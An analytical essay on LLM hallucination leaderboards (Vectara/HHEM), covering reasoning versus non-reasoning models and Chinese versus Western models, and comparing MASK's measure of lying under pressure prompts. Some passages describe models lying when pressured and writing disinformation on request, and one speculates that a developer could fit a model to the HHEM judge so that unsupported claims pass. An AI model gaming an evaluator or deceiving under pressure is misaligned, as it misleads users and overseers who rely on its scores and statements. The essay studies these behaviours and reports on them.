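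*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) provides some evidence that wording matters in this way. Among several ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to summarize, those that put more of the summary in new words tended to score lower on SummaC, an automatic measure of consistency based, like HHEM, on entailment. The rewording may have introduced errors, or SummaC may have had trouble recognizing paraphrases. Either way, staying close to the source's wording should help a model score well.

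People judged the summaries differently. One method had GPT-4.1 extract the most important sentences and then write a summary using them as a guide. Two PhD students assessed five systems and rated this one's summaries the most concise (4.42 out of 5), but the least complete (2.77) and the least faithful (3.98). In one example, its summary of instructions for cutting vegetables into thin sticks left out the final cutting step. Such omissions can make instructions useless, but a judge that only checks whether the document supports the summary's claims won't penalize them.

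### Reasoning models on the original board

Vectara tested several models with more and less reasoning, as well as reasoning models that have a close non-reasoning relative:

| Less reasoning | Rate | More reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% |
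| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |

The top three rows are the most informative, because they compare a model with itself. Thinking made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More effort cut GPT-5's rate by 3.5 percentage points, well beyond what chance would normally produce, even though its summaries grew from 84 to 96 words. o4-mini also did better at high effort than at low effort, but chance could explain a difference of that size. (At its default setting, o4-mini's rate was 4.6%.)

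Both large increases are in pairs of separately released models, which differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering. This suggests that training matters more than the reasoning itself, which fits Vectara's finding that R1's reasoning did not make V3 hallucinate more. The gaps between GPT-4o and o1, and between the two Gemini models, are small enough to be due to chance.

A good test would be to run one of the open models with its reasoning on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow this, but Vectara ran all six with reasoning off. Their hallucination rates, between 2.2% and 4.4%, therefore don't show how they perform with it on.

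The original board gives little reason to think that reasoning models are bad at summarizing, because their ranks varied widely. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort was fourth, with a hallucination rate of 0.8%, and o1-mini tied with GPT-5 at 1.4%. But o3, a larger and newer model than o3-mini, had a rate of 6.8%, and QwQ was among the twelve worst.

### Why reasoning models did worse on the current board

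When Vectara launched the current board in late 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and was not in the top 25. R1 had been an outlier among well-known models on the original board, but was now one of several reasoning models with high rates.

Harder documents should raise every model's rate, and Vectara found higher rates on longer articles and on more complex ones. But the rates rose unevenly, even for two models that were too close on the original board for their order to mean much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 2.9% on the original board to 3.3% on the current one, which it led at launch. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, went from 2.4% to more than 10%.

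The new instructions are an unlikely cause, since they should mostly make summaries shorter and more literal. The length cap could make summaries of short documents less accurate, because 20% of a 50-word passage is ten words, and a model compressing that much may drop a qualification. But that problem isn't specific to reasoning models.

Results from FaithJudge, whose prompt is similarly strict but whose sources are short, also count against the instructions. These are some of the rates listed in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

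| Model | Hallucination rate according to FaithJudge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.52% |
| GPT-4o | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.05% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.44% |

The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, R1-0528 and o3-mini all had lower hallucination rates than GPT-4o, so strict instructions don't by themselves put reasoning models at a disadvantage. However, FaithJudge runs on o3-mini and may be lenient toward similar writing. That could improve o3-mini's own score, but it less obviously explains the good results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1-0528.

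The documents and the judge remain as possible explanations. Longer documents give a model more to connect and more to misread, and they allow longer summaries. At a fifth of the article's length, a summary of a 5,000-word article could be 1,000 words, or more than 60 statements at 15 words each. If reasoning models write longer summaries than other models, the length formula would penalize them much more heavily than on the original board.

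The change of judge could also have affected models unequally. HHEM-2.3 catches many more hallucinations than the open version of HHEM-2.1. If reasoning models had been making subtle errors that the earlier judge missed, their rates would rise more than other models' rates. But the new judge could be wrong more often about reasoning models. A conclusion that combines facts from distant parts of a long manual may be correct but hard for a small classifier to verify. Vectara could separate the effect of the judge from that of the documents by running HHEM-2.3 on the summaries from the original board. If GPT-5 at high effort stayed near 1.4%, the documents would be the main cause of its higher rate on the new board.

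The announcement also only partly compares reasoning models with others. It lists notable reasoning models with high rates, but doesn't give the number of non-reasoning models that also exceeded 10%, and it doesn't compare any model with and without reasoning. Vectara was still updating the board in May 2026. The lowest rate in March was 1.8%, down from 3.3% at launch, so low rates are possible on the new documents, but that drop doesn't show whether reasoning helps or hurts a given model.

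### What independent studies found

Yuan and Zhang's comparison, first released in December 2025, is the largest independent one covered here. They gave GPT-4.1 and three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) the same simple summarization prompt for 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news, chat conversations, scientific papers and chapters of novels. They concluded that the reasoning models produced the most faithful summaries.

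Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. When the prompt contained no example summaries, GPT-5 averaged 72.9 on AlignScore, another automatic measure of whether a source supports a text. GPT-4.1 averaged 72.2, o3 69.6 and o1 65.7. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 grew when the researchers put two example summaries in the prompt, because GPT-4.1 fell to 57.6 while GPT-5 fell only to 70.0.

The published tables also seem to contain errors. The scores for GPT-4.1 with step-by-step prompting are identical with and without examples, down to the second decimal place. With examples, o1 has exactly the same scores as GPT-4.1 with step-by-step prompting on three of the eight collections. Without examples, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 score 98 to 99 on novels and 41 to 47 on how-to guides, whereas o1 scores 69 and 94. The tables seem to combine results from two scoring setups. If so, the comparison between GPT-5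 and GPT-4.1 without examples may still be sound, but o1's average isn't comparable with theirs.

The two PhD students also preferred GPT-5, rating its faithfulness 4.42 out of 5 against 4.22 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's summaries were about 25% longer relative to their sources, and the students rated them more complete but much less concise. A person giving marks out of five can take off little for a small slip in a long summary, whereas under Vectara's pass-or-fail method the same slip fails the whole summary.

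Yuan and Zhang also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before it answered, using how-to guides, scientific papers and tables of results. Faithfulness fell as GPT-5 reasoned more, whereas on Vectara's original board, high effort was much better than minimal effort. Yuan and Zhang suggest that GPT-5 "over-thinks" the source. The results might conflict because of the documents, since scientific papers are far longer than Vectara's news items, or because of the software that scored the summaries. Either way, more reasoning is not a reliable way to make GPT-5 more faithful.

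They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on news, scientific papers and tables, with limits on its thinking of 0, 256 and 1,024. According to AlignScore, a little thinking was best for all three kinds of document:

| Thinking limit | News | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.989 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.987 |

For scientific papers, however, SummaC scores were highest with the largest thinking limit, while for tables they were highest with no thinking. Because the two automatic measures contradict each other, the safest reading is that the effect of thinking on faithfulness is small or depends heavily on the document.

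ApplyBoard, a company that advises students on studying abroad, reported less favorable results for reasoning models in November 2025. Its paper, *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested models on questions about visas, admissions and scholarships. With minor exceptions, reasoning lowered the share of claims that the question and reference material supported, because the models added details that the references didn't contain. Some merged the rules of different countries or invented plausible conditions. This was more common in smaller models.

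But the study also divided answers into small units and counted the unsupported or contradictory ones. On this measure, the "thinking" versions of GPT were among the best, so whether reasoning looked harmful depended on the measure. Answering a student's question is also a different task from summarizing. A helpful adviser should think of things the student didn't ask about, and a model may have learned to do the same.

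In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully much smaller reasoning models answered questions from a supplied passage. On questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version. The study compares reasoning models of different sizes, so it shows that smaller ones are less faithful to the text than larger ones, but not that reasoning is the cause.

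The researchers also had another model check every sentence of the reasoning and found that only 6% of the small model's chains were free of unsupported sentences. This sounds worse than it is, because the length formula applies here too. If a chain has 20 sentences and each has a 13% chance of being unsupported, only about 6% of chains will be clean. Some of the flagged sentences were also irrelevant to the answer, and 39% of chains were clean when the researchers counted only the steps that mattered most to it.

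Still, that is well below 67.4%, so the model often gave a faithful answer after unfaithful reasoning. The same could happen in summarization, where HHEM grades only the final text. A reasoning model's hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how well it keeps errors in its reasoning out of the summary.

Training can make a reasoning model's answers more faithful to their source, at least on questions like those in the five sets Nie and colleagues used. When they rewarded the 1.5B model only for correct answers, the average share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but the reasoning became less faithful and the answers less accurate. When they also rewarded each reasoning step that HHEM-2.1 judged faithful, and had the model redo steps that failed, 79.8% of answers were faithful and accuracy improved.

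### More statements, more inference or more recall?

A reasoning model might fail more summaries than other models because it makes more statements, draws conclusions the document doesn't state, or adds facts from memory.

Longer summaries, which make more statements, explain little of the difference between reasoning models and other models on the original board. o1's summaries were five words shorter than GPT-4o's, thinking added only two words to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and R1 wrote less than V3. QwQ and R1-0528 are the clear exceptions. Length could matter more on the current board, where long documents allow much longer summaries. Vectara publishes average lengths there too, so readers can check whether the reasoning models with high hallucination rates also write the longest summaries.

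For R1, the evidence favors recall. Most of its extra failures come from benign additions, which seem to be mainly facts it would already have learned in training.

But adding remembered facts doesn't seem to be a general problem with reasoning models. o3-mini and GPT-5 at high effort rarely failed on the same fragmentary news items, so a model can reason at length without doing this. Yao and colleagues found that whether reasoning improves recall depends on how developers train the model. Models that first learned from examples of reasoning and then trained with rewards, like R1, became better at answering from memory. Most models that received only one of these kinds of training became worse. MiMo-7B, for example, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA's trivia questions after training with rewards alone. If a model like that filled gaps from memory, its additions would more often be false.

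Inference is the more plausible explanation for the current leaderboard. A manual about processor pins leaves fewer gaps for a model to fill from memory than a news fragment does, but it has many details that a model could connect. ApplyBoard's researchers saw models invent conditions and merge rules, which looks like this kind of error. Inference might also explain why GPT-5 was less faithful to scientific papers when it reasoned more, though Yuan and Zhang did not sort the errors by type.

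This is still a guess, because no published study of the current board's summaries shows what the failures are. Some could be sound inferences that HHEM-2.3 wrongly rejected, and others could be misreadings of a long text. To find out, researchers could have one model summarize the same long documents with its reasoning on and off, then ask people to label each flagged statement as remembered, inferred or misread.

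## Do Chinese models score worse than Western ones?

As a group, Chinese models did not score worse than Western ones on Vectara's original board, and on the current board the two groups are about level. The impression that they do worse comes mainly from two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which had far higher hallucination rates than their American counterparts in early 2025. The best evidence for a wider gap is a University of Hong Kong study, but its "faithful" score measures more than whether a model keeps to a source.

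### The original board's last table

Vectara's August 2025 table has 161 entries, 33 of them from Chinese developers. The median hallucination rate was 4.0% for the Chinese models and 4.6% for the other 128, nearly all of which came from North America or Europe. Rates above 10% were also a little rarer among the Chinese models (4 of 33, or 12%) than among the rest (24 of 128, or 19%).

This comparison flatters the Chinese models, because the table still includes Western models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and Llama 2, while all of its Chinese models date from 2024 or later. It is fairer to take a recent large model from each of the main developers:

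| Developer | Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group (China) | Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1.1% | 89.5% |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| Google (US) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 2.8% | 100.0% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-4.5 | 3.7% | 99.1% |
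| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 98.2% |
| Meta (US) | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 100.0% |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4 | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.5% | 98.7% |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium, August 2025 | 11.4% | 98.3% |

The median hallucination rate is 2.8% for the five Chinese models and 4.4% for the six Western ones. Eleven models are too few to show that the Chinese ones are better, but these results don't suggest that they are worse. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that got most of the press coverage, came tenth out of eleven, so readers who knew only its results would have been misled about the other Chinese models.

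Some smaller Chinese models also did well. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B had a rate of 1.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had 2.2%. Even Qwen3-0.6B, with only 0.6 billion parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, against 4.8% for Claude 4 Opus. That difference could be due to chance or to length, since Claude's summaries averaged 110 words and Qwen's 65. Still, nobody would expect the two models to be close on a test of general ability. The board measures something much narrower, so a country's position on it is weak evidence of how advanced its models are.

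### The four Chinese outliers

Two of the four Chinese models with rates above 10% are very small: Qwen2.5-0.5B (25.2%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (15.8%). Western models of roughly that size and age were no better. Llama 3.2 1B had a rate of 20.7%, Apple's OpenELM-3B 24.8%, and Google's Gemma 1.1 2B 27.8%. Alibaba's next generation of very small models had much lower rates, 3.7% and 4.4%.

The other two are R1 (14.3%) and QwQ-32B-Preview (16.1%). American reasoning models from around the same time had much lower rates, including 2.4% for OpenAI's o1, 1.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 0.8% for o3-mini at high effort. So among reasoning models in early 2025, the Chinese ones scored much worse. But a good part of the gap probably came from the metric, since R1's extra failures were mostly true information added to the summary, and QwQ wrote by far the longest summaries on the leaderboard.

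The margin didn't last. DeepSeek's updated R1-0528, from May 2025, had a rate of 7.7%, and OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, had 6.8%. Chance could produce a difference of that size on 1,000 documents each. By August, the best American reasoning model was again well ahead of DeepSeek's, with GPT-5 at high effort scoring 1.4%, but two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2 and Finix, had lower rates than GPT-5.

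### The current board

The switch to a new leaderboard in late 2025 raised hallucination rates for models from both countries. Vectara singled out six reasoning models for rates above 10%, and R1 was the only Chinese one. DeepSeek-V3.2 was near the top, in a group with models from Mistral and IBM that were "not far behind" the leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. By March 2026, Finix led the new leaderboard too, with a rate of 1.8%.

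CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models, compiled figures from the board for a selection of newer models in May 2026:

| Chinese model | Rate | Western model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.1% | GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 10.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
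| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Chinese and Western models have the same median hallucination rate, 10.1%, and you can't tell from a model's rate which group it belongs to. All the models except GPT-5.4 Mini fall between 8.6% and 12.0%, and each rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

These figures are less certain than those in Vectara's own tables because CodingFleet's page has some slips. It puts Qwen 3.5 Flash's score in a row labeled Qwen 3.6 Flash (a footnote explains this), and it gives DeepSeek V3.2's rate as 5.3% in one place and as 5.8% or 6.3% elsewhere. Both groups are also missing some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, which Vectara had not yet tested. An error of a point or two in a few rows would shift the medians slightly but would not create a clear gap between the two groups.

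### Is Finix fitted to the judge?

Finix led both boards. Its developer, Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay, does not appear to have published an account of how it trained the model.

Finix did not get its low rate by skipping hard documents or writing short summaries. On the original board, it answered 99.8% of the documents, and its summaries averaged 87 words, slightly more than most. On the current board, they averaged 172 words. Its lead on the original board means little, because its 0.6% represents about six failed summaries and Gemini 2.0 Flash had about seven. Its lead on the current board is much more solid. Finix scored 1.8% there, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 3.3% at launch, with a margin of about 0.4 points.

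A less innocent explanation is that Ant Group trained Finix on a signal resembling HHEM. This would have been easy, because the original documents, the prompt and HHEM-2.1-Open were all free to download. A developer could have a model write several summaries of each document, score them with HHEM, and train the model to write more like the best ones. Nie and colleagues did something similar when they rewarded reasoning steps that HHEM-2.1 rated as faithful, and the answers became more faithful. But such training can also teach a model to phrase claims in ways HHEM tends to accept, whether or not the document supports them. HHEM can't detect the unsupported claims that result, because it mistakenly rates them as supported.

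Vectara writes in its notes to the original board that none of the models it chose "were trained on our model's output". It concedes that this could happen later, but calls it unlikely because it plans to keep changing both the judge and the documents. This is only weak reassurance about Finix, since Vectara has no obvious way of knowing what signals an outside developer used. But there is no evidence that Ant Group trained Finix on such output.

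The current board offers a partial test. Its documents are private, so Finix's lead there can't come from having trained on them. It also uses a newer judge, HHEM-2.3, which outsiders can't download. But HHEM-2.3 may miss some of the same errors as HHEM-2.1, so a model fitted to the older judge might keep some of its advantage. A more convincing test would have people, or a judge unrelated to HHEM, grade a few hundred of Finix's summaries alongside Gemini's. If Finix still had about half of Gemini's hallucination rate, its lead would be real.

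Ant Group may also have built Finix to stick closely to documents, which makes sense for a company that handles financial records. Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth on the original board, presumably has a similar purpose. A specialized model's score is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Leaving Finix out moves the Chinese median on the original board only from 4.0% to 4.1%, so it barely affects the comparison between countries.

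### What can distort a comparison between countries

#### Thinking settings

Vectara ran all six Qwen3 models with thinking off but ran IBM's Granite 3.2 with thinking on, so the hallucination rates of Qwen3-8B (3.0%) and Granite 3.2 8B (8.7%) reflect different settings as well as different developers. The setting probably wasn't the main reason for the gap, since the earlier Granite 3.1 8B had almost the same rate (8.6%). But with thinking on, Qwen3's rates might have been closer to QwQ's.

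A developer's rank can depend heavily on the reasoning effort at which its model is tested. GPT-5's hallucination rates at minimal and high effort differ by almost six times as much as the Chinese and non-Chinese medians do.

#### Versions and hosts

Different releases of what sounds like the same model can also have very different hallucination rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1.1% in its March 2025 version to 2.6% in its June version. DeepSeek-V3's rate roughly doubled after its March 2025 update. According to Vectara's notes, it accessed DeepSeek-V2.5, V3 and V3-0324 on DeepSeek's own service under the same name, "deepseek-chat". The name evidently referred to different models at different times, so anyone trying to reproduce a score needs the test date as well as the name.

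Many Chinese models have downloadable weights, so several companies may host the same model using different software and degrees of compression. Vectara, for instance, tested a version of GLM-4.5-Air that stores its parameters in 8-bit format. CodingFleet reports that DeepSeek V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 5.8% on one host and 6.3% on another, while Llama 3.3 70B had rates of 4.1% and 4.9%. The first difference is within the range expected by chance, and the second is just outside it. These figures suggest that hosting may affect scores slightly, but not enough to turn a good score into a bad one.

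#### Refusals

Kimi-K2's rank is hard to interpret because its 1.1% hallucination rate covers only the nine in ten documents it summarized. Qwen2.5-Max refused even more often, summarizing only 88.8% of documents, but all the other Qwen models summarized every document. Vectara ran most of those others from downloaded copies but accessed Qwen2.5-Max through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers. This suggests that a filter in the hosted service, rather than the model itself, caused the refusals.

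Refusals were not specific to Chinese models. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had an answer rate of 91.2%, while DeepSeek's V3 and R1 summarized every document when run through the company's own service. Refusals also don't explain the low hallucination rates of Finix, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, since Finix summarized 99.8% of the documents and the other two summarized all of them.

#### Length

Some of the Chinese advantage over Anthropic's models may come from shorter summaries. Claude 4 Sonnet's summaries averaged 116 words and had a rate of 4.5%, while Qwen3-14B's averaged 82 words and had a rate of 2.2%. If Claude had written 82 words with the same chance of error per word, the length formula gives

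$$1-(1-0.045)^{82/116} \approx 3.2\%$$

which would cut the gap from 2.3 points to 1.0. Chance could explain what remains.

#### Language

According to Vectara's notes, the judge supported only English at the time, and the original documents were mostly British and American news. Models trained largely on Chinese text might be at a disadvantage on this material, but the scores of Zhipu's and Alibaba's models suggest that any disadvantage was small. The bigger limitation is that the board doesn't cover summaries of Chinese documents.

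HHEM might also be less accurate on text by Chinese models. The RAGTruth summaries that Vectara used in training the open version all came from Western models. If Chinese models tend to phrase things differently, HHEM could miss more of their errors or wrongly flag more of their faithful summaries. To check, researchers could label a sample of summaries from both groups by hand and compare HHEM's sensitivity and specificity on each.

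#### Which models get tested

Alibaba, which releases its models in many sizes, made 18 of the 33 Chinese entries on the original board, and DeepSeek made another six. The Chinese median therefore mostly reflects Alibaba's models. The table has no models from ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent or MiniMax. The German company TNG assembled its Chimera model from DeepSeek's models. The medians above count Chimera as Western, but counting it as Chinese would also be reasonable and would hardly change the result. Classifying models by nationality will become less meaningful as developers increasingly build on each other's open models.

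### The University of Hong Kong study

A test from Hong Kong gives the clearest support for the view that Chinese models hallucinate more. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, evaluated 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting, with separate scores for "factual" and "faithful" hallucination. A higher score means fewer hallucinations. The university published the full results in HKU's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), and these are some of them:

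| Model | Faithful score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 100 | 72 |
| o3 | 100 | 49 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 96 | 64 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 88 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 49 |
| Kimi | 80 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 | 76 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 33 |

The average faithful score was 86 for the 14 American models and 73 for the 23 Chinese ones. Because the questions were in Chinese, unfamiliarity with the language can't explain the Chinese models' lower average. The Chinese models also scored lower on the factual questions, most of which had no source text.

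However, the sample questions on HKU Business School's *Hallucination* page show that the faithful score combines two kinds of task, neither of which is summarization. In one, the model has to follow an exact instruction, such as using the word "trees" three times in a short essay or describing the sky without the word "sky". A model that writes "trees" four times has failed to follow the instruction, but it hasn't added anything to a source. In the other, which is closer to Vectara's test, the model reads a passage about ancient gold and silver objects and has to say whether a statement about it is correct. The statement, that the objects found by archaeologists matter more than the written records, is wrong because the passage never compares the two. Here the model is checking a claim, much as HHEM does, instead of writing a summary.

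The test also appears to be small. Jiang and colleagues marked each faithfulness answer as right or wrong, and all 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of four, as they would be if the test had 25 equally weighted questions. With 25 questions, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 16 points, Doubao's lead over GPT-4o would come from two questions, and the average gap between the two countries would be about three questions. The researchers don't report how many questions involved a source text, so we can't tell whether the gap comes from faithfulness to a passage or from counting words.

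The choice of models also affects this comparison. OpenAI supplied six of the 14 American entries, and four of these scored 96 or 100. The Chinese entries came from 14 companies, including several whose models do badly on most tests. If we count only each company's best faithful score, the median is 84 for the five American companies and 80 for the 14 Chinese ones, a difference of one question. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score of any model. The study suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models were ahead of every Chinese model on this mix of tasks in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't show a general American advantage in faithfulness.

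Even that conclusion conflicts with Vectara's original board, where o3 (6.8%) and Claude 4 Opus (4.8%) had higher hallucination rates than Qwen3 (2.2% to 4.4%). The two tests probably reward different things. A model that follows precise instructions very well can still draw an inference in a summary, particularly under the original board's prompt, which required models to stick to the passage but did not explicitly ban inference.

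R1 did worse than V3 under both methods. In the Hong Kong study, it scored 12 points lower for faithfulness but three points higher for factual accuracy. The faithfulness gap amounts to about three questions, which is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with R1 being as factually accurate as V3 and more likely to go beyond the text.

The study's other main finding, that reasoning models hallucinate less, comes largely from the factual questions. HKU lists Claude 4 Opus and Qwen 3 among the models that do better with thinking on, but Claude's faithfulness score was four points lower with thinking and Qwen's didn't change. The Qwen result is mild evidence that Vectara's decision to leave thinking off did not greatly raise Alibaba's score.

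### Other tests with a source text

The Chinese model R1-0528 got one of the best results on FaithJudge. On FaithBench, another Chinese model, Qwen2.5 7B, came last when only unwanted hallucinations counted. But it was one of the smallest models tested, and Mistral 7B, a French model of the same size, had unwanted hallucinations in only three fewer of its 75 summaries.

In a more recent test, Chinese models scored in the middle. AIMultiple, a technology research site, wrote 204 questions based on financial articles published after the models' training data ended, and placed the material at different depths in very long inputs. Claude Fable 5 answered every question correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 98% correctly. The Chinese models Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GLM-5.1 scored between 87% and 95%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81%.

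The Chinese models may have had an easier task. AIMultiple scaled the inputs to how much text each model can accept, so Kimi and GLM received about 200,000 tokens, while Opus 4.8 received 850,000 and GPT-5.5 a million. AIMultiple found that the position of the material made no difference, but the total length may still have mattered. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen 3.6 Plus had a million-token input, so it is the fairest to compare with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Here too, the two Claude models, from a single American company, were further apart than the Chinese models were from GPT-5.5.

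## Does a better score mean a more honest model?

A better summary score does not mean a more honest model. Tests that come closer to measuring honesty rank models quite differently. DeepSeek's R1 did better than V3 on the test that measures lying most directly. Chinese models trail Western ones on tests that require them to answer or cite from memory, but those results depend heavily on how much a model knows.

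### What a test of honesty needs

Testing a model's honesty requires evidence of what the model believes and a situation in which it might say something else. The model could be under pressure to state a falsehood, or face a question it can't answer, with the option of saying so. Vectara's test includes neither situation. The document supplies the facts, so the model needs little other knowledge, and nothing in the prompt encourages a false summary over an accurate one. A model also gets no credit for declining to summarize.

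A short computer program with no beliefs could earn a near-perfect score by copying the opening sentences of every article. R1 failed for calling *Weekly Idol* South Korean, but it very probably believed this, so it was failing to follow instructions rather than lying. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *HalluHard* that tests of this kind may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate, because keeping to a supplied text is so entangled with following instructions.

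An unmarked addition can still mislead readers about the document, but it is dishonest only if the model can tell which details came from the document and hides the difference. Researchers could check by asking the model afterwards where each detail came from. If R1 answered that "South Korean" wasn't in the text, its addition would look like carelessness about the rules.

### MASK: lying under pressure

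Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 examples, each about a proposition whose correct answer is known. They ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the test's public leaderboard page, gives the example of asking whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answers conflict, it counts as having no belief about the proposition.

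The model also receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to say something false. In 27% of the private examples, the prompt includes a confidential fact and encourages the model to give the user a different story. These examples skip the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the fact. Another 21% include a partial draft with falsehoods for the model to continue, and 12% are requests for disinformation. A judge model then identifies which version of the proposition each answer asserts, and a program compares the versions. In a sample of 150 examples that the researchers labeled by hand, the automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

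The score is

$$\text{honesty} = 1 - P(\text{lie})$$

where $P(\text{lie})$ is the share of examples in which the model's statement contradicts its belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often models were explicitly honest, and none of the models they show managed it in more than 46% of cases.

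Six of the ten models whose lying rates they list also have summary scores mentioned in earlier sections:

| Model | Hallucination rate, original board | Lying rate, MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 48.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort on the original board) | 0.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 42.9% |

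The two models with the worst summary scores, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lied least. R1's lying rate was 10.6 percentage points lower than V3's, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. By this measure, R1 was more honest than V3, even though R1 was the one criticized in headlines for making up answers.

Six models are too few to show that good summarizers generally lie more, but some might because they are very obedient. A very obedient model will stick to a passage when told to, and it will also write a misleading press release when pressured to. Its obedience would improve its summary score and worsen its MASK score. This also suggests a weakness in MASK as a measure of honesty, because a model that writes disinformation at a user's request isn't deceiving that user, although it is helping to deceive other people.

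The results show no clear difference between countries. xAI's Grok 2 had the highest lying rate of the ten models, at 63.0%, followed by DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's R1 lied slightly less than GPT-4o. The comparison may be a little generous to DeepSeek, because the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them on models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and aimed for prompts that worked on those. The figures also date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's Chinese or Western models.

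MASK shows that knowledge can increase while honesty decreases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring rule may partly explain the lower honesty scores, because a weak model with no consistent belief about a proposition has no belief to contradict, and so has fewer opportunities to lie.

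### AA-Omniscience: guessing instead of abstaining

Honesty also involves admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that lets models do this, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, each with one short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no documents or search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

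A grading model sorts the responses into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{index} = 100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

and the hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that most tests encourage guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and an abstention doesn't change the score. But a model that never answered would have an index of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

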